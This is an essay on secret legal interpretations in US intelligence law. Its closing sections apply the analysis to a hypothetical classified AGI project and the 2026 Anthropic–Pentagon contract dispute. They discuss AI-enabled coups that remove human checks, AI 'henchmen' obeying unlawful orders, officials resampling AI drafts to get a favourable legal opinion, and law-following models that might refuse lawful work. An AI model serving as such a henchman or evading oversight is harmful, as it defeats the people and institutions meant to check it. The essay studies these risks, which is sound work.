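Nelson also rejected a legal fiction, found in the work of the 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone, that citizens are present when Parliament makes a law because their representatives are. Officials rely on a similar idea when they answer complaints about secret law by saying that Congress knew about it.

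Law might not be public even if the government tells each citizen separately what it is. Celano, in *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, imagines a government that mails each citizen the laws in a sealed envelope. Everybody knows the law, but nobody knows that the others know it. Celano concludes that public law has to be common knowledge. The members of Congress who read about the phone records in a secure room were in a similar position, because each could learn the facts but could not discuss them with the voters whose support they needed to change the law.

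### Reasoning that no critic reads

A more practical objection is that legal reasoning gets worse when nobody outside the government can criticize it. The clearest example is Yoo's unreviewed memo on Stellar Wind, but the phone-records program is another. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five Supreme Court justices suggested that collecting a great deal of information about a person might trigger constitutional protection even if collecting a little does not. Manes notes that lawyers raised this point soon after the Snowden leak and that the FISA court had apparently never considered it. Judge Eagan's August 2013 opinion relied on the 1979 case about a single caller.

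However, the evidence is seriously biased, because most of the secret opinions that outsiders have examined became public because somebody leaked them, sued for them or objected to them. Dull and competent opinions attract less attention, so nobody can say how much worse the average secret opinion is than the average published one. Publication also does not produce agreement. Shane observed in *The NSA and the Legal Regime for Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that lower courts and serious commentators still disagreed about the legality of the NSA's programs after the leaks. But secrecy clearly reduces the chance that somebody will find a mistake and be able to get it fixed.

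### Rules meant only for officials

If the point of publishing law is to guide people's behavior, perhaps a rule that only officials follow can stay secret. MacIntosh supports this with the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's distinction between conduct rules, which govern what the public does, and decision rules, which govern how officials respond. For example, "do not steal" is a conduct rule, while "be lenient with people who stole from need" is a decision rule, and it might be better if thieves did not know about it.

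The argument works for MacIntosh's example, where the hidden rule treats people better than they expect. Most secret interpretations in intelligence law instead let officials collect more information than a reader of the statute would expect, and the people affected cannot complain that an official broke a rule they have never seen.

Manes illustrates the effect with the government's terrorist watch lists. For years the government disclosed only that it added names on "reasonable suspicion", without saying what a person had to be suspected of or how to get off a list. It put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List because an FBI agent had misunderstood a form, then fought her lawsuit. The mistake came to light at trial, about eight years after she sued.

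Celano thinks law should be public partly so that it can guide people, but also because officials can't be held to account otherwise. He thinks other values can outweigh these reasons, so whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. That seems right, and it means that the fact that a rule is addressed to officials isn't enough to justify keeping it secret. Citizens most need to see the rules that limit the government, so that they can notice violations.

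### Whether the public can authorize secrecy

A better defense is that democracies openly create institutions that work in secret. Congress publicly passed the law that set up the FISA court, and voters know that the CIA exists. MacIntosh argues that secret laws can derive their legitimacy from such public rules and from elected officials.

This defense is sound only for the secrecy that Congress authorized. The 2015 act openly lets the government publish a summary in place of a FISA court opinion, so secrecy that meets the act's conditions has democratic support. But when Congress set up the court in 1978, it agreed to secret rulings on individual targets, not to secret rulings on what the statute means for everyone. The law professor Heidi Kitrosser proposed a useful limit, which Goitein adopted: the government may carry out a law in secret only if the public can trace its actions to a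 public law. The CIA's secret operations can meet this test, but an unpublished interpretation that greatly expands a statute cannot, because the public text no longer describes the power.

MacIntosh goes further and defends what he calls "logically private" laws, which benefit the public but would not survive if the public knew of them. After an attack, for example, people want the government to stop the terrorists, and the President authorizes harsh measures. Secrecy keeps those measures in place when the public's resolve fades. MacIntosh compares this to Ulysses, who gave his crew instructions beforehand because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind.

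By definition, such laws fail Immanuel Kant's test, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. MacIntosh would answer that the public is sometimes mistaken. That is true, but his comparison to Ulysses is weak because Ulysses chose the restraint himself, whereas the American public in 2001 did not choose bulk collection. Under this scheme, the people who want to keep the program also decide whether the public has lost its nerve or changed its mind for good reasons.

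There is little evidence that the public panics, since Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records after the Snowden leaks but kept the more useful Section 702. MacIntosh himself suggests that people should not be "morally astonished" when they discover a valid law. The phone-records ruling seems to fail that test, since even the legislator who introduced the Patriot Act said Congress had never meant to allow bulk collection.

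MacIntosh questions the critics' consistency. He thinks people would have applauded if they had found out that President Bush had secretly outlawed torture. They probably would have, which suggests that some of the anger about secret law is about its content rather than its secrecy. But secrecy makes good rules less dependable too, because a prisoner could not have invoked a secret ban, and the President could have lifted it without anybody noticing.

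He also defends secret treaties, with the example of two leaders who quietly make peace while their populations still hate each other. Nelson's example is the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939, whose secret provisions divided Poland. Citizens in either case would be unable to tell which kind of treaty their leaders had signed.

### Separating the law from the facts

The government's most common defense is that publishing a rule would reveal an operation. If terrorists know what gets a person onto a watch list, they can avoid doing it. According to Manes, courts have accepted this reasoning and let agencies withhold rules that would disclose intelligence methods. But a claim that something is a "method" needs checking. *Illegal Secrets* (Condon, 2014) criticized the government for calling torture an intelligence method and so protecting it from disclosure.

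Goitein takes a middle position. She accepts that many legal opinions mix analysis with sensitive detail, but argues that lawyers who expected to publish their analysis would write it separately. FISA court opinions since the leaks show that this is often possible. The two interrogation memos of August 2002 show it too, since the government could have published the definition of torture in one without the list of techniques in the other.

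Separation is harder when the legal question is whether a word in the statute covers the secret technique. How hard depends on whether a more general statement of the ruling would still be informative:

- **"Search."** The reported ruling of March 2026 can be stated as "narrowing collected data to one American's messages is a search". This tells an adversary almost nothing about the software.
- **"Facility."** The 2007 ruling that this word covered the gateways for international communications would have revealed where the NSA was listening. A court could have said only that a facility may carry the messages of many people who are not targets. Readers would have learned how broad the reading was, though an expert might have guessed the rest.
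- **"Service provider."** The government published the rulings on this term in 2023 with the type of service blacked out. Readers learned that the company had won, but not which other companies the reasoning protected.
- **"Relevant."** The legal question was whether the government could collect nearly everyone's records because a few might matter. Any honest statement of the answer discloses bulk collection.

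In the last case the government had to choose between revealing the program and keeping the law secret. Newspapers had already reported the collection in 2006, which weakens any argument that revealing it would have led terrorists to change how they communicate. Adversaries would have learned somewhat more from official confirmation than from a press report, for example that the program was still running. That harm would have been real but small compared with leaving voters unaware of what a major statute allowed.

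Goitein's position therefore covers most cases but not all. Where law and fact cannot be separated, the size of the legal change should count heavily. Manes proposes judging a secret law by how much it affects the public, how unforeseeable it is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy will last and how many people inside the government know. A predictable reading that affects a few foreign targets for a year is much easier to defend than the phone-records ruling, which did badly on nearly all of these criteria.

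### Advice that says no

Privacy may also help a lawyer refuse. If OLC had to publish every answer, a president who heard that his plan was illegal would face embarrassment even if he dropped it, so he might stop asking. The events of March 2004 give this argument some support, because Comey and Goldsmith got Bush to change Stellar Wind by objecting in private. But their threatened resignations would have been public, and the prospect of exposure probably helped make their refusal effective.

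The argument justifies confidentiality for drafts, doubts and abandoned plans. It is much weaker once lawyers approve a plan and the government acts on their advice, because the advice then works as a rule. The Supreme Court made roughly this distinction in the *Sears* case.

### Vague words

Vague legal standards may do more than secrecy to keep people from knowing what intelligence law allows. The law professor Jonathan Hafetz, whose work Manes discusses, argued that such standards are often the problem. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles most cases in advance, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Standards normally become clearer as courts decide more cases, but Hafetz found that in national security they tend to expand and give officials more discretion. If he is right, publishing everything would sometimes leave the law unclear,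 because the government has no precise rule to publish.

This account fits Section 215 well. "Relevant" and "associated with" are both standards. The government stretched "relevant" from a suspect's records to almost everybody's, and the court's orders left the NSA to define "associated with". But vagueness does not explain Yoo's reading of FISA, because he left out the 15-day wartime limit, which is a precise rule.

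Secrecy also helps keep legal standards vague, because standards become clearer when people argue about borderline cases and courts publish the results. When a court hears only from the government, each approval can become the starting point for a larger request, as the 2004 opinion on internet metadata did for the collection of phone records. Clearer drafting would give officials less room to stretch a statute, and publishing the opinions would make it harder for them to do so unnoticed.

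### When lawful replaces wise

A program can be a bad idea even if the legal interpretation that permits it is correct. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once worked at the Department of Homeland Security, thinks the intelligence agencies are badly equipped to notice this. She calls their approach "intelligence legalism". Her definition, quoted in *Beyond Intelligence Legalism* (2015), has three parts: rules with the status of law rather than policy, some limited enforcement by courts, and power for lawyers.

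Schlanger (2014), in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, argued that this system does not fully evaluate civil liberties. In *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, published by Just Security, she wrote that hundreds of people in the intelligence agencies ask whether a program is lawful, but very few ask whether it is worth the loss of privacy. A legal right can stop a program, but a privacy interest that falls short of a right gets little or no weight, even if most citizens would care about it. Complying with the rules also takes so much work that little attention is left for anything else. Of more than a dozen offices dealing with compliance or civil liberties, she counted two with a role in policy.

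Court approval reassures people, and officials cite it as proof that a program is appropriate, although the judge decided only that the program was legal. Schlanger noted that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report on Section 702 had little effect because the board did not call the surveillance illegal.

Legalism helps explain how an agency can sincerely say that it follows the law even though the public has never agreed to what it does. An analyst follows the agency's procedures, the agency's lawyers rely on the Justice Department, and the department relies on a judge's order. Each may truthfully say that they are following the law. But inside the agency, the lawyers' approval ends the discussion of whether the power is wise, and a secret interpretation creates that power without the debate in Congress and the press that a public law would receive.

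In *Infiltrate the NSA*, published in *Democracy*, Schlanger proposes putting more people who care about civil liberties inside the agencies and giving them real influence. This would help with programs that are lawful but unwise. It would not give the public a say, and the insiders could not tell voters when they lost an argument.

### Bad faith and sincere error

Schlanger portrayed the NSA as an agency committed to complying with the law, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review each other's work. A critic argued in Just Security's *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules* that officials since September 11 had instead decided what they wanted and then found lawyers to approve it.

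The article's best evidence is about the meanings of words. A Defense Intelligence Agency handbook told analysts to "adjust their vocabulary" because the surveillance rules gave common words special meanings. Clapper defended his 2013 answer to Wyden partly by saying that "collection" had a specific meaning for him. In December 2013, when a senator asked whether a bill meant to end bulk collection would in fact end it, the Deputy Attorney General said that would depend on how the court interpreted the bill.

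An analyst who uses an agency's special definitions can be acting in good faith, because the analyst is following the rules as the agency taught them. Using such a definition to answer a senator who plainly means the ordinary word is a sign of bad faith. So is hiding an opinion from colleagues who would probably object, leaving out a contrary provision that the author knows about, or telling a court less than one knows. However, the government did eventually tell the FISA court about the conflict between its phone-records orders and another privacy statute, and the judges who approved the program had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. There was probably both good and bad faith, in different people at different times.

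Honest legal mistakes require different remedies from interpretations written to reach an answer an official wants. A sincere lawyer who has made a mistake needs a second reader, an opponent in court and a chance to reconsider. Threatening him with punishment might only make him more cautious about lawful programs. An official who wants a particular answer can get around a second reader by choosing who it is or controlling the facts that reader sees, as the White House did when it limited who could read Yoo's memos. Stopping that official requires investigators who can obtain documents without his permission, and penalties for misleading a court or Congress.

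Intent is hard to prove even with the documents. The Justice Department's ethics office and the senior lawyer who overruled it had the same record of the interrogation memos, but they disagreed about whether Yoo had acted in good faith.

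## How secret interpretation could govern a classified AGI project

A classified AGI project would be a secret government effort to build or control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. No such project is publicly known, so any account of the law inside one relies heavily on projection. But the government already uses commercial AI models on classified networks. In 2026 it fought one of its suppliers in court after the two disagreed about who should limit that use.

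### What is on the public record

Some government rules on AI are classified. President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security (White House, 2024) said that a classified annex covered further sensitive issues, such as countering adversaries' use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy mentioned another classified annex, containing "special initiatives". In June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which said a classified annex would follow within 90 days. It is not publicly known whether he issued it.

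If these annexes contain binding rules, they are secret law in Goitein's sense. Outsiders cannot tell whether the annexes also interpret any statute. No classified OLC opinion on AI is publicly known. Just Security noted that Congress has not addressed the use of AI in Section 702 surveillance, and that any analysis by the FISA court remains classified. So there is good evidence of classified AI policy, but no evidence yet of a secret interpretation like the one of Section 215.

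### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Hegseth set out his strategy in a 9 January memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The memo directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This language lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits, without further limits from the vendor.

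According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the department used the model. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

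Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in March Hegseth made the designation formal.

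Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws, and it got opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, and that Hegseth had violated the statute he relied on in that case. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The judge thought the threat to compel Anthropic's help was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

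On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government supply chains. The vote was two to one, and the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticized the ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

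The outcome matters for whether the law allows mass surveillance with AI, though neither case was about that question, because a company that insists on limits beyond the law now risks losing government business. Even the California judge, who ruled for Anthropic, accepted that the department may choose its own vendors.

### Who decides what is lawful

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the wording, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". Any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other listed authorities. After public criticism, OpenAI added on 2 March that nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance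 of Americans.

The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, pointed out that such limits leave the government to decide what they mean. The contract refers to existing law, and the Pentagon is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A company that disagrees can usually dispute the interpretation only afterwards, perhaps months or years later. It could also end the contract, but the government would already have used the system in the disputed way.

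Classified law makes this problem worse. If OLC secretly decided that a statute allowed some new kind of surveillance, every "any lawful use" contract would then allow it too, without anyone amending the contract, and the vendor might not know. Anthropic's old terms prohibited mass surveillance whether or not the Justice Department thought it was legal.

One of OpenAI's two main answers was that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The text partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date. However, the permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) drew attention to that phrase. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that a national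 security lawyer consulted for the post doubted the limits would survive a change in the law. Whether later changes in the law affect the contract may already matter, because Trump's June memorandum required the Pentagon to update the weapons directive within 90 days.

Even if a contract fixes the wording of a statute as of signing, the government's interpretation of it can still change, as the secret reading of Section 215 shows. A lawyer who reinterprets a 2026 law in 2028 will normally say that the law always had the new meaning. And if the government already had a secret interpretation when the parties signed, the contract would preserve it.

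OpenAI's other answer is better. It runs the models on its own cloud, with a "safety stack" that includes software for detecting prohibited uses, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. Unlike a lawsuit, a technical block can stop a use immediately. But in his memo Hegseth demands models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and in his memorandum Trump tells agencies to ensure that no company can "disable or degrade" an AI system their missions depend on. So it is unclear how much blocking the government would tolerate.

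*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a draft Pentagon contract with OpenAI requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this language and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation the same day.

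The government argues that a private company should not set military policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that vendors would never have a "veto power" over the department, and Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The concern is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can forbid surveillance could also forbid something the public wants. But this is a reason for Congress and the courts to set the limits, as Tillipman concluded, and not for government lawyers to set them in secret.

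### A hypothetical memo on purchased data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency wants to find people in the United States who may be helping a foreign government. Data brokers sell records of Americans' movements, purchases and browsing, and the agency pays for access to those of 50 million people. An AI system links the records, infers who associates with whom, and produces a list of 200 names. No person reads anything except the list. The agency asks OLC whether it has "collected" the 50 million people's information or put them under "surveillance".

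This case is invented, but the Pentagon does buy such data. For example, the US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide (Laperruque, 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*).

Under rules from 1982, which The Intercept (2014) quoted from a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook, information once counted as "collected" only after an employee had received it for use in official duties and had done something that showed an intent to use or keep it. Electronic data also had to be "processed into intelligible form". A lawyer could have argued that data held only inside an AI model had not been "collected", because an AI system is not an employee and the numbers inside a model are not intelligible.

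The Defense Department replaced that definition in 2016. Information now counts as collected when an intelligence component receives it, officials said in an account published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, a comment in a national security law journal, lists the main exceptions: data that only passes through a system, data that somebody views without saving or using it, and data held for another agency without access for intelligence purposes.

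A lawyer who wanted to approve the program could write a classified memo along these lines:

1. The agency has not collected the 50 million people's records. They stay on the broker's servers, where the model analyzes them, and the agency receives only the 200 names.
2. Collecting them would be allowed anyway. The Pentagon's manual counts information as publicly available if the public can buy it, and intelligence components may generally collect such information about Americans for an authorized mission.
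3. The analysis is not surveillance. FISA defines electronic surveillance in terms of acquiring information with a device, and the model only analyzes records that somebody else has already gathered.
4. The official who gave the model its instructions did not search for an American, because the official did not name one.

Step 1 is weak. The exception for viewing data does not cover data that the agency uses, and the model used all of it to choose the names. The fact that nobody read the records does not rescue the argument, because the current definition of collection depends on receipt and does not mention reading. The 2016 change therefore closed the loophole that would have suited AI best. The Astral Codex Ten post says officials reserve the word "collecting" for searching a database, which fits the old rule better than the current one.

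Step 2 needs little secret interpretation, because it relies on a public definition. If the step is right, the agency would have to follow rules on how long it keeps the records and who may see them, but it could still buy them. Whether the purchases are constitutional is less clear. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for some phone location records, and Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that its purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment. No independent court has ruled on those reasons either.

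The third step also matches what officials have long maintained. According to Laperruque, the government uses "surveillance" to mean the initial collection of data but not what analysts later do with it, even when they deliberately search it for an American. Just Security made a similar point about AI companies' assurances, which rest on the assumption that "surveillance" does not cover purchased data. An official who accepted this memo could tell the Senate that the department does not conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and the statement would be true under the department's definition of the word.

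Step 4 is the most open to argument. Pentagon rules require searches of unreviewed data about Americans to be narrow and justified in writing. The FISA court's reported ruling of March 2026 covered filtering for one American's messages, whereas this official asked for suspicious people in general. Restore the Fourth (2026) warned that AI tools could make the rules on searches irrelevant. Examining 50 million people and returning 200 names probably counts as a search for those 200, but no public rule clearly settles this.

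OpenAI's amended contract would prohibit some of this, because it bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. It also excludes agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a new agreement. But a lawyer could argue that nobody deliberately tracked the 200 people, because the model chose them. Laperruque observed that neither OpenAI nor the laws named in the contract have given a general definition of "tracking" or "monitoring".

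### Other words an AGI project would need

An AGI project would do more than analyze data. It would need computing power, engineers and secrecy, and it might operate abroad. Its lawyers would have to interpret several statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes:

- **"Necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense."** Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, presidents have required companies to fill defense orders before others. Hegseth's threat depended on a broader use of the act, to make a company supply a product without its usual restrictions. A secret opinion could extend this to retraining a model or handing over its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
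- **"Electronic communication service provider."** The broad 2024 definition, if Congress restores it, could cover data centers that run AI models as well as those that carry messages.
- **"Detrimental to the national security."** The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application if an agency makes this finding. AI companies keep many of their methods as trade secrets and never apply for patents, so the project's lawyers would need either a generous reading of the act or some other power.
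- **"Covert action."** This means an activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends to hide its role. The President must approve it in a written finding and report it to Congress. But the definition excludes "traditional" military activities, and Congress has put secret military operations in cyberspace into that category. An opinion that an AI-run operation was traditional would avoid the finding.

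These are projections, and lawyers might answer each question sensibly. But Hegseth gave Anthropic three days when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, so at least one of these questions could arise quickly.

### Fewer people who could refuse

Stellar Wind depended on lawyers who could threaten to resign and on telephone companies that wanted letters of assurance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argued that AI could make leaders less dependent on other people's cooperation. If AI systems do the work, a leader needs fewer officials, engineers and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order or report it.

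Their subject was the illegal seizure of power, which is much more extreme than a mistaken reading of a surveillance law. The mechanism could still work on a smaller scale. Examining the records in the hypothetical case would once have taken thousands of analysts, some of whom would have wondered whether it was allowed. With AI, a handful of people could run the program, and the White House could choose them as carefully as it chose the readers of Yoo's memos.

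Another Forethought essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively opposed merging the leading AI efforts, mainly because this would concentrate power. The Anthropic dispute is another reason not to merge them. The public learned what "any lawful use" might permit because a private company refused to accept that term and explained why. A team inside a single classified project could have raised the same objection only with other people who had clearances.

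Competition among AI companies made the disagreement public, but it gave Anthropic little leverage because the government could more easily replace a company that objected. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Tillipman quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting at least one competitor to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want."

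Congress might learn less from AI companies. In August 2026 OLC concluded that executive privilege can cover some of a president's communications with private advisers, according to Just Security's *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (2026). A later order, described by the law firm Sidley, requires government contractors to coordinate with the White House before answering congressional requests about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or the contracting agency decides is privileged. An AI company that disobeyed could lose its contracts.

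Even people who have access may not understand the system they are supposed to judge. The law professor Ashley Deeks named this problem in the title of her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. AI systems are often hard for even their developers to understand, and classification adds a second barrier when national security agencies use them. Legislators, judges and many officials have to get through both barriers.

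This is a particular problem for legal opinions, which have to describe a program accurately. Yoo's opinions on Stellar Wind did not, and an AI system would be harder to describe. Hegseth's memo calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, so an accurate description could be out of date in a month. A project could deal with this by making each approval expire when the model changes significantly.

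### Legal opinions written by AI

An AGI project would probably also use AI to write its legal advice, since a system that matches people at intellectual work could draft an OLC opinion in minutes. It is not publicly known whether the government has used AI for a classified legal opinion.

An AI model on a classified network could have quickly checked Yoo's draft for omissions, such as FISA's 15-day wartime exception, without anyone else learning of Stellar Wind. A second model could write the opposing brief that no outside lawyer is allowed to submit.

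But officials could also keep asking a model until they got the answer they wanted. Suppose only 10 percent of its drafts support a doubtful program. If an official requests 20 independent drafts, the chance that at least one is favorable is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. The official could then file that draft and delete the other 19. A human lawyer asked the same question 20 times will notice and may complain to somebody.

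As a fairly simple remedy, the project could keep every draft and instruction in a log that officials cannot edit, and give an inspector general access to it. This would be better than the records of Stellar Wind, where investigators had to reconstruct conversations from memory. The log would not help if an official gave every model the same misleading description of the facts.

A person would still have to take responsibility for the opinion, because the defense of relying on official advice applies only if a responsible official gave it. An official who signed whatever the model produced might formally meet this requirement, and the opinion would then protect everyone involved even though no person had thought about the law.

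### AI that obeys the law

As a safeguard, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents, especially those used by governments, to comply with core legal requirements and refuse illegal orders. Agents without this design could serve as what the paper called "AI henchmen", loyal to whoever gives the orders and willing to break the law for them.

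The proposal would do a lot to prevent plainly criminal orders. Its effect on secret interpretations is less clear, because developers have to decide whose reading of the law the model follows. If the model treats OLC's opinions as binding, as officials do, it will carry out a program that rests on a bad one. In 2001 a model built this way would have accepted Yoo's memo, perhaps more consistently than the NSA's staff did, since no copy of it would ask to see the reasoning or threaten to quit.

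A model could instead rely on published statutes and court rulings. It might then have refused to help with Stellar Wind, because FISA's text called its procedures exclusive. But it would also refuse some lawful operations whose legal basis is complicated, and its reading of the law would come from whoever trained it. The government could fairly say that this gives the vendor the veto Hegseth complained about, even if the vendor never intended it.

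As a compromise, the model could accept classified opinions on questions the public law leaves open, but stop when an opinion contradicts a statute's text or a published ruling and refer the conflict to someone outside the program, such as an inspector general or the FISA court. Under this rule, Yoo's memo would have reached a second reader within days instead of after about 18 months. The rule works only if the program's managers cannot switch it off or choose who receives the referral. A demand for "minimal refusal rates" would discourage developers from including it.

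### The case for secrecy

An AGI project would have better reasons for secrecy than the phone-records program had. Somebody who learned about that program could at most try to avoid being recorded, while somebody who copied a model's weights would have the model without paying for the research or the training. Even a short description of a training method might save a rival months. Trump's memorandum orders agencies to help companies protect their models, including from "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers.

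Details of the safeguards can also be sensitive, because a list of the requests that trigger a monitoring system would help people avoid it. Sometimes the legal question would reveal a capability. If OLC had to decide whether the model acquires the "contents" of a communication when it guesses what people said from the times and lengths of their calls, anyone who saw the question would conclude that the model could guess well.

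These are strong reasons for hiding the weights, the methods and some of the capabilities. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the law, because a lawyer rarely needs the weights or the training method to explain what a statute allows. For most of the questions above, the project could publish an answer and withhold the facts:

| Legal question | What the government could publish | What it could withhold |
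|---|---|---|
| Does AI analysis of purchased data count as collection, a search or surveillance? | The answer and the reasoning | The brokers, the types of data and the model's methods |
| Can the government compel a company to change or hand over a model? | The statute it relies on and how far the power extends | Technical specifications and security arrangements |
| Whose interpretation of the law does a government model follow? | The order of authorities, and who resolves a conflict | The tests and monitoring that enforce it |
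| When is an AI-run operation a covert action? | The general test | The operation and its target |

The director of national intelligence has already publicly interpreted "collection" for AI models, in guidance from November 2024 that Feldman analyzed. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model does not normally collect its training data, because the agency cannot access that data in its original form. But if the agency trains the model further on information about Americans, it must follow its usual rules for that information. The rules on searches may then apply to every prompt.

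Publishing the guidance let an outsider find problems with it. Feldman, a law student at Yale, objected that the rules for databases make little sense for a model. For example, if the agency later has to delete one document, it may have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove that document's influence. He thinks the guidance pushes agencies toward commercial models that they cannot inspect. He may be wrong to want looser rules, since models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. But officials can now consider his objection, and the guidance revealed nothing about any particular model.

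Some questions would still be too revealing to answer in public, such as the one about guessing the contents of calls. For those, the project could use the methods already proposed for other secret law: a notice that an interpretation exists, an unclassified summary and an expiry date. A four-year expiry date would be far too late for a technology that changes every few months. Instead, the government could be required to publish its interpretation once a commercial model had the same capability.
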